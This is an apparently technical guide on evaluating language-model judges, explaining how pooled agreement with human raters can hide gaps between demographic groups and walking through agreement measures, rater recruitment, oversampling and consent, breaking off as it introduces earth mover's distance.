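# Measuring how well a language-model judge agrees with different demographic groups of human raters

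## What a single agreement figure leaves out

A language-model judge is a large language model that rates or labels text in place of a person. The text it rates, called an item here, may be a comment, a chatbot's answer or a whole conversation. Organisations use judges to score benchmarks, moderate content and grade the results of automated attacks on AI systems, because a model can rate large volumes quickly and repeatably. Before relying on a judge, they compare its ratings with those human raters gave the same items. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, calls for outside evaluators to make that comparison on a representative sample.

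Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, describe the usual procedure. Several people rate each item, and the evaluator combines their ratings into one "gold" label and counts how often the judge gives the same label. The result, called pooled agreement, is a single figure for all the raters. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable dynamics in AI, has a typical example, though it compares the judge with each rater directly instead of using a gold label. Six raters each checked 30 model responses against a rubric. The judge agreed with them in 86.7% of the 180 comparisons, and raters who had the same items agreed with each other in 88.9% of 90 comparisons. On that evidence, the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.

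Six raters are enough to test a rubric but far too few to compare older raters with younger ones, or women with men. Such comparisons matter because a judge with high pooled agreement can still agree closely with one group of raters and poorly with another. A group here means the raters who share a value of a demographic attribute, such as one age band. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) argue in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* that on subjective tasks it matters whose judgments a judge reproduces as well as how accurate it is. The gap is the difference between two groups in their agreement with the judge, and pooled agreement doesn't show it.

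### How raters can disagree without anyone being wrong

Some disagreement comes from error, as when a rater misreads the question or marks a false statement as true. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, therefore warn that disagreement alone does not make a task subjective. They reserve "subjective" for judgments that have no single objectively correct answer, such as whether a reply is interesting or suitably cautious.

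Raters can legitimately disagree about offensiveness, politeness and safety for at least two reasons. One is unclear instructions. Guerdan and colleagues point to missing context, which leaves an item ambiguous, and to incomplete definitions, which leave a word like "toxic" vague. The same person may then find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable, but must choose one if the form offers only those two options.

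Raters can also disagree because they weight the same qualities differently. Cao and colleagues asked seven people to compare pairs of chatbot responses, first on separate qualities such as specificity and then overall. On 21 pairs that had divided language models, the raters agreed 92.8% of the time about which response had more of a given quality, but only 57.6% of the time about which was better. The study is small and its cases were hand-picked, but it shows a kind of disagreement that training raters on the facts would not remove.

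An average rating can hide which raters a judge agrees with. In the data of Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a Reddit comment mocking laws that restrict what women can do with their bodies. On a five-point scale, two of the men chose the second-lowest point and two the middle. Two of the women chose "not offensive at all", one the middle and one "very offensive". The average is the same for both sexes, but a judge that picked the middle would match two of the men and only one of the women. Eight raters are too few to show anything general about men and women.

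Language-model judges also disagree with people mostly on items that people disagree about among themselves. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with a held-out human on texts where two other humans had either agreed or disagreed. In the studies with more reliable human coding, agreement fell from about 0.89 where the two humans had agreed to 0.66 where they had disagreed. The paper attributes much of this drop to ambiguity in the texts or the coding instructions, which seems right. But when raters disagree about a text, any label matches some of them and not others, so the make-up of the rater pool also influences the score most on these texts.

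### Percent agreement, chance correction and correlation

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters, or a rater and a judge, give the same label. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians sort 20 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17, so their percent agreement is 85%.

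Cohen's kappa corrects that figure for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

One obstetrician labelled 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other labelled 45% abnormal. Two people labelling at random at those rates would agree on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52% of them. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

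Krippendorff's alpha has the same purpose but is calculated from disagreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For the obstetricians that is 1 − 0.15/0.48, again about 0.69. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha extends directly to many raters and to data with missing ratings, so it is useful when each rater has seen only some of the items.

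Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. If raters mark 95 of 100 conversations safe, a judge that answers "safe" every time reaches 95% agreement but a kappa of zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found the same kind of gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement in safety ratings and recommends reporting both.

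Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If a rater gives four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 even though the two never agree. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models as judges of factual answers. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human average, but only 27 also met a standard based on kappa. The other nine ordered the answers much as people did, but their scores didn't match people's closely enough.

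Each of these statistics repairs some fault in a cruder one. None of them, computed over the whole pool, reveals a gap.

### One pooled figure, many possible judges

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 ratings, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The judge matches 82% of group A's ratings and 62% of group B's. That makes 656 matches plus 124, or 780, so the evaluator reports 78% agreement with human raters. This figure is 4 percentage points too low for group A and 16 points too high for group B, whose ratings the judge contradicts 38% of the time rather than the 22% implied by the overall figure.

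Pooled agreement is a weighted average, and the weights are each group's share of the ratings. Recruitment alone can therefore move it. Here is the same judge, with the same 82% and 62%, in front of four different pools:

| Group B's share of the ratings | Pooled agreement |
|---|---|
| 5% | 81% |
| 20% | 78% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 80% | 66% |

Readers can't recover each group's agreement rate from the pooled figure alone. With 800 ratings from group A and 200 from group B, a pooled 78% could mean 78% agreement with each group, or 90% with A and 30% with B. Agreement with B could be anywhere from 0% (if agreement with A is 97.5%) to 100% (if it is 72.5%), so the pooled figure narrows the possible range for the larger group but not for the smaller one.

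A test used to validate a judge can also favour the larger group. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether a judge can replace a human rater, simulated a larger and a smaller group of raters with different correct labels for each item. A judge that followed the larger group passed at high rates, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. The paper describes this as proper behaviour when the aim is to preserve what raters share, and recommends variants of the test when the aim is to represent each perspective.

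The effect also appears in real rater pools, though less starkly. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used a set of chatbot comparisons that both crowdworkers and screened experts had rated. On the items where the judge gave the same answer in both presentation orders, three judges all agreed more with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Over all items the gap shrank to between 2 and 4 points, and for two of the judges the margin of error included zero. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction was the same each time. Crowdworkers and experts are not demographic groups, but the same arithmetic applies. Jha concludes that a claim of the form "our judge agrees with humans X% of the time" is partly a statement about whom the evaluator hired.

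Whether a judge looks lenient can depend on which rater it is compared with, even when the raters share a profession. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), clinicians and four judges decided whether a medical AI's responses were appropriate. One clinician accepted 52% of a set of 50 responses and another accepted 70%. All four judges looked lenient compared with the stricter clinician, by 14 to 32 percentage points, but the evidence of leniency was weaker when they were compared with the other.

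### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An analyst can test whether groups of raters rate differently by comparing their ratings on the same items, without running a judge. Testing whether the judge matches one group better also requires the judge's ratings, which must be compared with each group's separately. If either comparison shows a gap, it does not establish whether group membership is the cause.

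Two groups of raters can label comments differently even when the judge agrees equally well with both. Suppose ten comments are ordered from harshest to mildest. Every rater in group A labels the first seven offensive, every rater in group B labels only the first three offensive, and the judge labels the first five offensive. The judge agrees with each group on eight of the ten comments, although the groups disagree with each other on four.

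| | Comments labelled offensive | Judge's agreement with the group |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 to 7 | 80% |
| Group B | 1 to 3 | 80% |
| Judge | 1 to 5 | |

The groups disagree with each other on four of ten comments, which is a large difference in what they find offensive. Yet the judge agrees equally well with both, differing from each group's labels on two comments, with a kappa of 0.6. The judge is too lenient by group A's standard and too strict by group B's, but an agreement figure alone doesn't show this because it treats both kinds of error as equal.

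Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, found much the same pattern in real data. They used 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 112 people. Earlier work on that dataset had found that groups defined by race and gender rated differently. White men, for instance, were more likely to call a conversation safe. When Movva and colleagues correlated the ratings of GPT-4, a leading model at the time, with the average ratings of each of ten such groups, no group's correlation stood out from those of random sets of raters of the same size. However, the margins of error were wide, and they judged the dataset too small to settle whether GPT-4 agrees equally with all the groups. Other studies do report gaps, and in those the judge often agreed most with white raters.

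Individual raters differed widely in how strongly their ratings correlated with GPT-4's, and they differed about as much within a demographic group as across the whole pool. The standard deviation of these correlations was 0.107 across all raters and ranged from 0.075 to 0.132 within groups. A rater's race and gender were therefore of little use in predicting how well the model would match that rater.

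A gap in agreement between two groups may come from the texts each group rated. Suppose the judge agrees with raters in every group on 89% of clear texts and 66% of contested ones, the rates from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. If four-fifths of group A's texts are clear and four-fifths of group B's are contested, the judge will agree with A on 84.4% of texts and with B on 70.6%, a gap of nearly 14 points even though the raters in the two groups do not differ.

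### Who needs the breakdown, and the order of the work

People who build judges need agreement figures for each group because they choose between candidate versions. A version that matches group A at 82% and group B at 62% scores 78% in the pool above, which is higher than a version that matches both groups at 77%. A builder who looks only at the pooled figure will ship the first version without knowing that the second agrees with group B 15 percentage points more often.

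A buyer's users are rarely the people who validated the judge. A company whose users are split evenly between groups A and B needs the group figures to work out that it should expect agreement nearer 72% than 78%, provided the groups' ratings carry over to its own material.

The data an auditor needs often no longer exist. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to check a grader for bias, and a check by group needs ratings that can still be linked to the people who gave them. Jha tried two further datasets but could use neither, because in one no two people had rated the same item, and the other contained only averaged scores, with no record of who gave which rating.

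The work then goes in this order:

1. Choose the groups that matter for the judge's intended use, recruit raters from each, and record their attributes alongside every rating.
2. Choose a measure of agreement, and decide whether to compare the judge with a group's individual ratings, their mean or their full distribution.
3. Correct for the noise that makes a small group look less well matched than it is.
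4. Work out how small a gap the study could detect with the raters and items it has.
5. Test whether item difficulty or rating habits, such as a taste for the ends of the scale, account for the gap.
6. Break the figures down by two or more attributes at once where the numbers allow, since a result for women and a result for Black raters do not add up to one for Black women.
7. Set the result against published comparisons.
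8. Report each group's figure with its margin of error, and decide whether to change the judge, limit its use or leave it alone.

Anyone planning a new study should do the detection calculation before recruiting, while it is still cheap to add raters to the smallest group.

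## Choosing the groups and collecting their ratings

Mistakes in recruiting raters are hard to fix later, because analysis cannot recover attributes that nobody recorded or the opinions of people who were not recruited.

### Who rates which items

In a crossed design, every rater rates every item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes one such study, DICES-350, which used 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States, and each answered 16 safety questions about every conversation. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the researchers counted that conversation as unsafe for that rater. They then removed 19 raters for low-quality work, which left 104 raters and 36,400 overall ratings.

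In a crossed design, every rater rates every item. This makes groups easy to compare, because a gap between them can't come from one group having rated harder items. But the median conversation took two minutes to rate, and at that pace the full set takes each rater nearly 12 hours. The time required limits the number of items, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that a larger set might reveal patterns that depend on the content.

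In a sparse design, each rater rates only some of the items. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, used a sparse design for POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 responses from 1,484 US raters. About 38,000 of these are ratings on a five-point scale, either of how offensive a Reddit comment is or of how polite an email is. The rest are rewritten emails and answers to reading questions. In the offensiveness task, each rater rated 50 of the 1,500 comments, which took a median of 13 minutes, and each comment received 8.7 ratings on average. At 8.7 ratings per item, the 36,400 ratings in DICES-350 would have covered nearly 4,200 items.

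This saving leaves small groups with few ratings per comment. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, put the white, Black and Asian shares of the offensiveness data at 79%, 13% and 8%. An average comment therefore has about 1.1 ratings from Black raters and 0.7 from Asian raters. If raters received comments at random, about half the comments have no rating from an Asian rater and three in ten have none from a Black rater. The analyst must then adjust for comparing groups on partly different comments, and a small group's average for a comment is often one person's rating.

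Discarding ratings so that every item has the same number does not ensure that each group has rated every item. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) kept three randomly chosen ratings per item so that heavily rated items would not dominate. This left 35% of the offensiveness ratings. The mix of raters stayed much the same, so most comments had no Asian rater.

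A better remedy is to divide the items among the raters within each group, so that every group rates every item but no single rater has to. Suppose a study has 1,000 items and four groups, and needs five ratings per item from each group. Each group must then supply 5,000 ratings, which 100 raters can do by rating 50 items each. For most new studies, this design is a sensible compromise between DICES-350 and POPQUORN.

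### International and merged datasets

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. The volunteers judged either how socially acceptable situations were or whether statements were hate speech. Each task had 300 items. The volunteers were unpaid, but could see how their answers compared with those of AI systems and of people like themselves.

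This attracts people whom paid platforms miss, but it doesn't produce a balanced sample of the world's population. More than 70% of the social acceptability ratings came from people who had lived longest in an English-speaking country, and nearly 80% came from people under about 30.

For *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) built DEMO by combining five datasets and converting their records of gender, age, race and education to common categories. The five are DICES-350, the two rating tasks from POPQUORN, a dataset of ratings of how intimate tweets are, and another of how positive or negative tweets are. The conversion has limits because DICES-350 records generations while the others mostly record age bands, and the raters who judged how positive or negative tweets are were all over 50.

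| Dataset | Raters | Items | Ratings per item | Attributes | Racial or ethnic shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 104 | 350 | 104 | gender, race, age, education | white 24%, Black 22%, Latino 21%, Asian 20%, multiracial 13% |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 262 | 1,500 | 8.7 | gender, race, age, education, occupation | white 79%, Black 13%, Asian 8% |
| POPQUORN, politeness | 506 | 3,718 | 6.7 | as above | recruited to match the US population |
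| NLPositionality, social acceptability | 612 | 300 | 38 | gender, ethnicity, age, education, religion, native language, country | white 60%, Asian 22%, Black 9%, Latino 6%, other 3% |
| NLPositionality, hate speech | 484 | 300 | 17 | as above | white 59%, Asian 21%, Black 9%, Latino 8%, other 3% |
| DEMO | 2,614 | 21,632 | 6.8 (from 4 to about 100) | gender, race, age, education | differ by source |

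The POPQUORN shares leave out Hispanic raters and other small categories. The NLPositionality shares are proportions of the ratings for which the rater's ethnicity was recorded.

DEMO contains DICES-350 and most of POPQUORN, so a finding in DEMO doesn't independently confirm one from either dataset. Analysts differ on which raters to keep. For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues kept 104, Movva and colleagues used 112, and the training and test sets that Orlikowski and colleagues list contain all 123. Anyone who reuses these datasets should state which raters they left out.

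The choice of items also affects the result. Pei and Jurgens drew most of their comments from the middle of the offensiveness range, where they expected a rater's background to matter most. Santy and colleagues also chose items that showed signs of subjectivity, such as controversy. Choosing such items is a good way to find a gap, but the gap may be smaller on a company's everyday traffic.

### Which attributes to record

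The judge's task is the best guide to which attributes matter. In one DICES-350 conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of white raters. Orlikowski and colleagues note that earlier research found the strongest effects where the content concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic comments. An evaluator whose judge will screen such comments needs to ask raters about sexual orientation, which none of the datasets in the table offers as a standard attribute.

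A demographic attribute can affect ratings on one task and hardly affect them on another. Pei and Jurgens found that raters with a college or graduate degree scored the same email about 0.14 points less polite than raters with only a high school education, but they found no clear difference by education for offensive comments. Their analysis adjusted for the item but not for the individual rater, so it treated 50 ratings from one unusual person as 50 separate pieces of evidence. The smaller differences are therefore less certain than the published margins of error suggest.

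Demographic attributes may also explain little about individuals. Orlikowski and colleagues trained a language model to predict each person's ratings. Adding the four attributes improved its predictions for people it had seen in training, but hardly at all for new people. Most of the gain came from raters with a unique combination of attributes, which let the model identify them individually. Group comparisons can still be useful, since an evaluator may need to know whether a judge works equally well for Black and white users even if race predicts little about any one person. But these results are a reason to record other attributes too, and Movva and colleagues suggest country of origin and past experience of online harm.

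### What merging and splitting cost

Analysts may be tempted to combine groups that have few raters, most often into "non-white", but this can cancel out the differences the study is meant to find. In the politeness data, Occhipinti and colleagues found that Black raters scored emails 0.028 above the average of all raters, on a scale from 0 to 1, while Asian raters scored them 0.027 below it. Combined in equal numbers, the two groups look almost exactly average. These differences are small, about a tenth of a point on the original five-point scale, but the two groups also differed in opposite directions when rating the intimacy of tweets, with Black raters above average (+0.048) and Asian raters below (−0.025).

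Merging groups can also hide a gap in agreement. On the NLPositionality hate speech data, Alipour and colleagues found that the ratings of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, correlated at 0.66 with those of white raters, 0.65 with Asian raters and 0.41 with Black raters. A single "non-white" figure would obscure that agreement was much lower for Black raters than for white raters, but almost the same for Asian raters. The correlation for Black raters may be low partly because there were few of them.

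Broad age bands can hide differences between the ages they combine. Compared with the youngest raters in POPQUORN, people aged 50 to 54 scored the same comments 0.14 points less offensive, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points more offensive. DICES-350 would put both in one group, "Gen X+".

A category such as "Asian" can be too broad. Homan and colleagues studied a larger set of DICES raters from India and the United States, and counted 46 South Asian raters separately from 24 other Asian raters. The South Asian raters were especially sensitive to how harmful a conversation was, a difference that a single Asian category would have hidden. Many of these raters were probably in India, so the difference may have as much to do with country as with ethnicity.

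Splitting a group makes its results less precise. The margin of error around a group's figure shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of raters, so dividing a group into halves makes each half's margin about 1.4 times as wide, and dividing it into quarters makes each quarter's margin about twice as wide. The POPQUORN offensiveness data has about 20 Asian raters, so an even split into South Asian and East Asian raters would leave about ten in each group.

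Combining attributes leaves even fewer raters in each group. Occhipinti and colleagues kept two genders, eight age bands, three racial groups and three levels of education, which makes 144 possible profiles. They had 251 raters for the offensiveness task, an average of fewer than two per profile, and the raters were very unevenly spread. Orlikowski and colleagues give counts for the same task before this filtering, and the ten most common profiles are all of white raters. The largest group, white women in their fifties with a college degree, has 17 people.

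It is safest to record raters' demographic attributes in narrow categories and merge them later. Before looking at the judge's ratings, the evaluator should write down how many raters a group needs to get its own agreement figure and which categories may be combined if they fall short. If a small group has no sensible match, reporting that it has too few raters is more useful than giving a merged figure that doesn't describe any of the groups in it.

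### Recruiting enough people from small groups

A representative sample is designed to describe a whole population, so it contains few people from small groups. To get 100 raters this way from a group that makes up 8% of the population, an evaluator would have to recruit 1,250 people.

Oversampling means recruiting more people from a small group than its share of the population would supply. Aroyo and colleagues did this for DICES-350, aiming for ten raters in each of 12 combinations of age group and race. The evaluator can then restore the population's proportions when calculating the pooled figure:

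pooled agreement = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × judge's agreement with that group)

Suppose a study recruits 100 white, 100 Black and 100 Asian raters, and the judge agrees with them 75%, 60% and 66% of the time. The simple average is 67%. Weighting the groups by their POPQUORN shares of 79%, 13% and 8% gives a pooled agreement of 72%. The weights should match each group's share of the people the judge will serve.

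Reweighting makes the pooled figure less precise, because it now depends mostly on the 100 white raters. To estimate the loss, survey statisticians give each rater a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. They then divide the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here the result is about 154, so the 300 raters give about the same precision as 154 raters from a representative sample.

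| | Representative sample of 300 | 100 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| White raters | 237 | 100 |
| Black raters | 39 | 100 |
| Asian raters | 24 | 100 |
| Precision of pooled agreement, in representative raters | 300 | about 154 |

That is usually a good trade-off for a study meant to compare groups. But reweighting can't replace recruiting more raters, because multiplying three people's ratings by ten still gives the opinions of three people. Groups of equal size can also be too small. DICES-350, which Movva and colleagues found too small for their comparison, has only 21 to 25 raters in each of its four main racial groups. The number of raters needed depends on how small a gap the study needs to detect.

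A sample is also representative only on the attributes used to draw it. The recruitment platform Prolific matched the POPQUORN raters to the US population on sex, age and race. Hispanic people make up about a fifth of that population, yet Occhipinti and colleagues had to leave Hispanic raters out because there were too few.

Quality checks can unbalance a carefully recruited pool of raters. The checks on DICES-350 removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black raters but none of 22 Latino raters, though these differences may be due to chance. Homan and colleagues flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, gave the same answer repeatedly, or worked suspiciously fast or slowly, and then inspected each case by hand. If a small group really does see the items differently, a check based on disagreement will tend to flag its members, so checks on speed and repeated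 answers are safer. Evaluators should report how many people each check removed from each group.

Nonbinary raters are missing from most published comparisons because most datasets contain hardly any. Movva and colleagues had none in DICES-350, and Homan and colleagues had one among 252 raters. Representative sampling doesn't help, because if one adult in a hundred is nonbinary, a sample of 250 will include two or three. Pei and Jurgens reported that nonbinary raters found comments 0.24 points less offensive than men did, but with so few nonbinary raters, one or two of them could produce that result.

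Occhipinti and colleagues removed all nonbinary raters from their data, so the comparison by race also excludes Black nonbinary raters. It would be better to exclude nonbinary raters only from the gender comparison, and to report that exclusion. Targeted or open recruitment can reach more nonbinary raters. NLPositionality has 858 social acceptability ratings from nonbinary volunteers, which is about 46 people if they rated as many items each as everyone else.

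### Consent, identity and categories outside the United States

Before they start, raters should know what they will see and what will happen to their answers. Pei and Jurgens warned participants about offensive content and asked for consent before showing any comments. They asked about demographics only after the rating was done, which keeps those questions from influencing the ratings. Prolific had already supplied some of this information, but Pei and Jurgens asked again so that people could describe themselves and agree to share it. They explained why they were asking and let people decline, and over 95% filled in the questionnaire.

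Removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity. In the politeness data, only one rater is an Asian woman in her sixties with a college degree, and anyone who knows she took part could find her ratings. The DICES consent form told raters that their de-identified answers might be published. An evaluator who plans to release individual ratings should also tell raters this, and should publish broader demographic categories than those used in the analysis.

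The form should let raters describe their own identity. The DICES survey let them tick several racial groups and several genders, or describe their gender in their own words. The evaluator has to decide how to count someone who ticks both "Black" and "white". Putting them in a multiracial group keeps the groups separate, but that group had only 13 people in DICES-350 and combines very different backgrounds. Counting them in both groups makes each group larger, but the groups then overlap and the analysis must account for that. Either method can work if the evaluator chooses it before seeing the results.

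Racial categories designed for the United States often fit badly elsewhere. In India, a US form would put nearly all raters in one category and miss differences of religion, region and language that may matter more. Santy and colleagues asked about religion and native language, and separated the country where someone had lived longest from the country where they live now. But to get usable numbers, they merged 87 countries into nine regions, such as "Protestant Europe" and "African Islamic". Raters from the "African Islamic" region, which covers dozens of countries, gave 316 social acceptability ratings for 300 items, or about one per item. An evaluator whose judge will serve users in Nigeria and Indonesia would do better to recruit properly in those two countries, using categories that people there recognise, than to collect a few volunteers from everywhere.

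## Choosing a measure of agreement between the judge and a group

The evaluator has to choose whether to compare the judge with a group's individual ratings, their mean for each item or their full distribution. That choice can determine whether the judge appears to agree more with one group than another.

The Reddit comment from Occhipinti and colleagues shows how. With the scale numbered from 1 to 5, the four men rated it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the four women 1, 1, 3 and 5. The judge was Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. It assigned the five possible answers probabilities of 0, 0.07, 0.40, 0.52 and 0.01, so its most likely answer was 4. Depending on the measure, it agrees equally well with both sexes or better with the men:

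| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that match the judge's most likely answer | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Distance from that answer to the group's mean | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Average distance from that answer to each rating | 1.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Similarity of the two distributions (1 is a perfect match) | 0.76 | 0.64 |

So few raters prove nothing about men or women in general, but the sums are short enough to check by hand.

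### Exact match with individual raters

The simplest measure is percent agreement, calculated over a group's individual ratings:

match rate = ratings in the group that equal the judge's / all ratings in the group

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They ran three models with three prompts each, compared the labels with every individual rating, and estimated how different factors changed the odds of a match. How much the raters disagreed about the text was by far the strongest predictor, and gender, race and education mattered much less.

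Much of the difference in match rates between groups comes from how much the raters within each group disagree with each other. If a group's raters split evenly between two answers, a judge that gives one answer can match at most half of them. Even the best possible judge will therefore have a lower match rate with a group whose members disagree more.

Match rates also depend on how often each group uses each label. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) reports that white men in DICES-350 preferred "safe" to "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one among all raters. Leaving "unsure" answers aside, a judge that called every conversation safe would match about 75% of white men's ratings and 67% of everyone's, an 8-point gap even though it ignores the conversations. Cohen's kappa, calculated separately for each group, would be zero for both.

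Exact match suits yes-or-no labels and unordered categories, but on longer scales, such as a five-point one, it discards too much information because it counts scores one point apart as complete disagreement. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark covering grammar and translation, human raters gave the same score only 51% of the time but came within one point of each other 79% of the time.

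### Correlation with the group's mean

Averaging a group's ratings of each item removes some of the disagreement between individuals. The usual way to compare a judge with those averages is Pearson's correlation:

r = Σ(jᵢ − j̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(jᵢ − j̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

Here jᵢ is the judge's rating of item i, mᵢ is the group's mean rating of it, and j̄ and m̄ are the averages over all items. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of ratings.

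Movva and colleagues used Pearson's correlation to compare race and gender groups. Their raters gave yes-or-no answers, so a group's mean was the share of its members who called a conversation unsafe. When GPT-4 gave only a rating from 1 to 5, its ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with the average of all the raters' answers, but this fell to 0.47 when the same ratings were converted to "safe" or "unsafe". An evaluator should therefore choose one answer format before comparing groups and use it for all of them.

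Correlation also falls when the items cover a narrow range, so the judge would appear to agree less with a group that rated only mild comments. The same is true for a group with few raters per item, because its mean ratings are noisier.

A more serious problem for many uses is that correlation, which ignores a constant offset, can hide a gap between groups. Suppose a judge and two groups rate five comments for offensiveness, and the judge's ratings are averages over several runs:

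| Comment | Judge | Group A's mean | Group B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 |

The judge's correlation with each group is exactly 1. But if a platform hid every comment rated 3 or higher, it would hide only comment 5 using the judge's or group A's ratings, and comments 3, 4 and 5 using group B's. The judge ranks the comments in the same order as group B but rates every one of them lower.

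*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, found that correlations between judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies. It advises interpreting correlation separately from agreement on the labels.

### The signed difference

The remedy is to report the average difference with its sign:

signed difference = average over items of (judge's rating − group's mean rating)

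In the table above, it is −0.2 for group A and −1.0 for group B. The report should explain what the sign means, because a negative figure indicates a lenient judge on a scale of offensiveness but a harsh one on a scale of politeness.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) shows that judges with similar correlations to human scores can differ in how far their scores are from those of humans. It compared two small open-weight judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with average human scores. Their correlations were 0.28 and 0.34, with margins of error that overlapped heavily. But LLaMA's scores were on average 27.7 points from the human average and Qwen's were 18.6, and those margins did not overlap. The average signed differences were +23.0 and +9.5. If a judge overrated every item, its signed difference would equal its average distance, so LLaMA's errors were mostly overrating, while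 Qwen's were more mixed.

Offsets also appear in much stronger models. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models answer ten questions about each of thousands of social media comments, from whether the comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. They calculated one hatefulness score for each comment from the models' answers and another from people's answers. The two sets of scores put the comments in nearly the same order (Spearman correlation 0.92), but all nine models reported signs of hatefulness more readily than the median human rater.

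That offset varied by question. The models were even more likely to apply the overall label "hate speech" than their general tendency predicted, but mostly less likely to mark a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, so evaluators should calculate the signed difference separately for each question, and for mild and severe items.

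A single statistic can also penalise an offset between the judge and the human raters. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared judges with the human mean using the absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation. This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items, with any offset counted as disagreement. For the five comments, it is 0.98 for group A and 0.65 for group B. It's a good summary when only one number can be reported, but it doesn't show whether the judge is too harsh or too lenient.

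### Absolute distance

Absolute distance ignores the direction of each error, so overrating one item can't cancel underrating another. The evaluator can measure it from the group's mean or from each rating:

distance from the mean = average over items of |judge's rating − group's mean rating|

distance from individuals = average over ratings of |judge's rating − individual rating|

In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured how far nine models' ratings were from group means on the POPQUORN data. Their statistical model allowed for some texts producing larger errors than others. They note as a limitation that the models gave whole numbers, while group means are often fractions. A judge restricted to whole numbers can't get closer than half a point to a mean of 2.5, even with perfect information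 about the group.

Schäfer and colleagues instead measured the distance between the models' ratings and those of individual raters. This is easy to interpret because it is in points on the scale. For offensiveness, the distance grew by about 0.01 points for each year of the rater's age, so it was about 0.4 points larger for a 65-year-old than for a 25-year-old. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) divides the distance by the range of the scale to compare tasks with scales of different lengths.

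The two distances can give different results, as they do for the Reddit comment. The mean rating is 2.5 for both sexes (0.375 on the 0-to-1 scale that Occhipinti and colleagues use), so the judge's distance from the mean is the same for both. Its distance from individual raters is 1.5 points for the men and 2.0 for the women.

The judge came half a point closer to the men only because the men disagreed less with one another. No single answer could have come closer than 1.5 points, on average, to four women who chose 1, 1, 3 and 5. For the men, an answer of 2 or 3 would have been only half a point away on average. The judge's answer exceeded the minimum possible distance by 1.0 point for the men and 0.5 for the women, so by this measure it did worse for the men. A study that reports the average distance from individual raters should also report this minimum for each group, which is the average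 distance of the group's ratings from its median rating on each item.

### Comparing whole distributions

A judge that gives only one answer can't reproduce the split in a group whose raters disagree. If the judge gives a probability for each answer, the evaluator can compare those probabilities with the share of the group that chose each answer.

The earth mover's distance, or EMD, treats the judge's probabilities as piles of earth along the scale. It is the least work needed to rearrange them into the group's distribution, where work means the amount moved multiplied by the number of scale points it travels. On a scale with K points:

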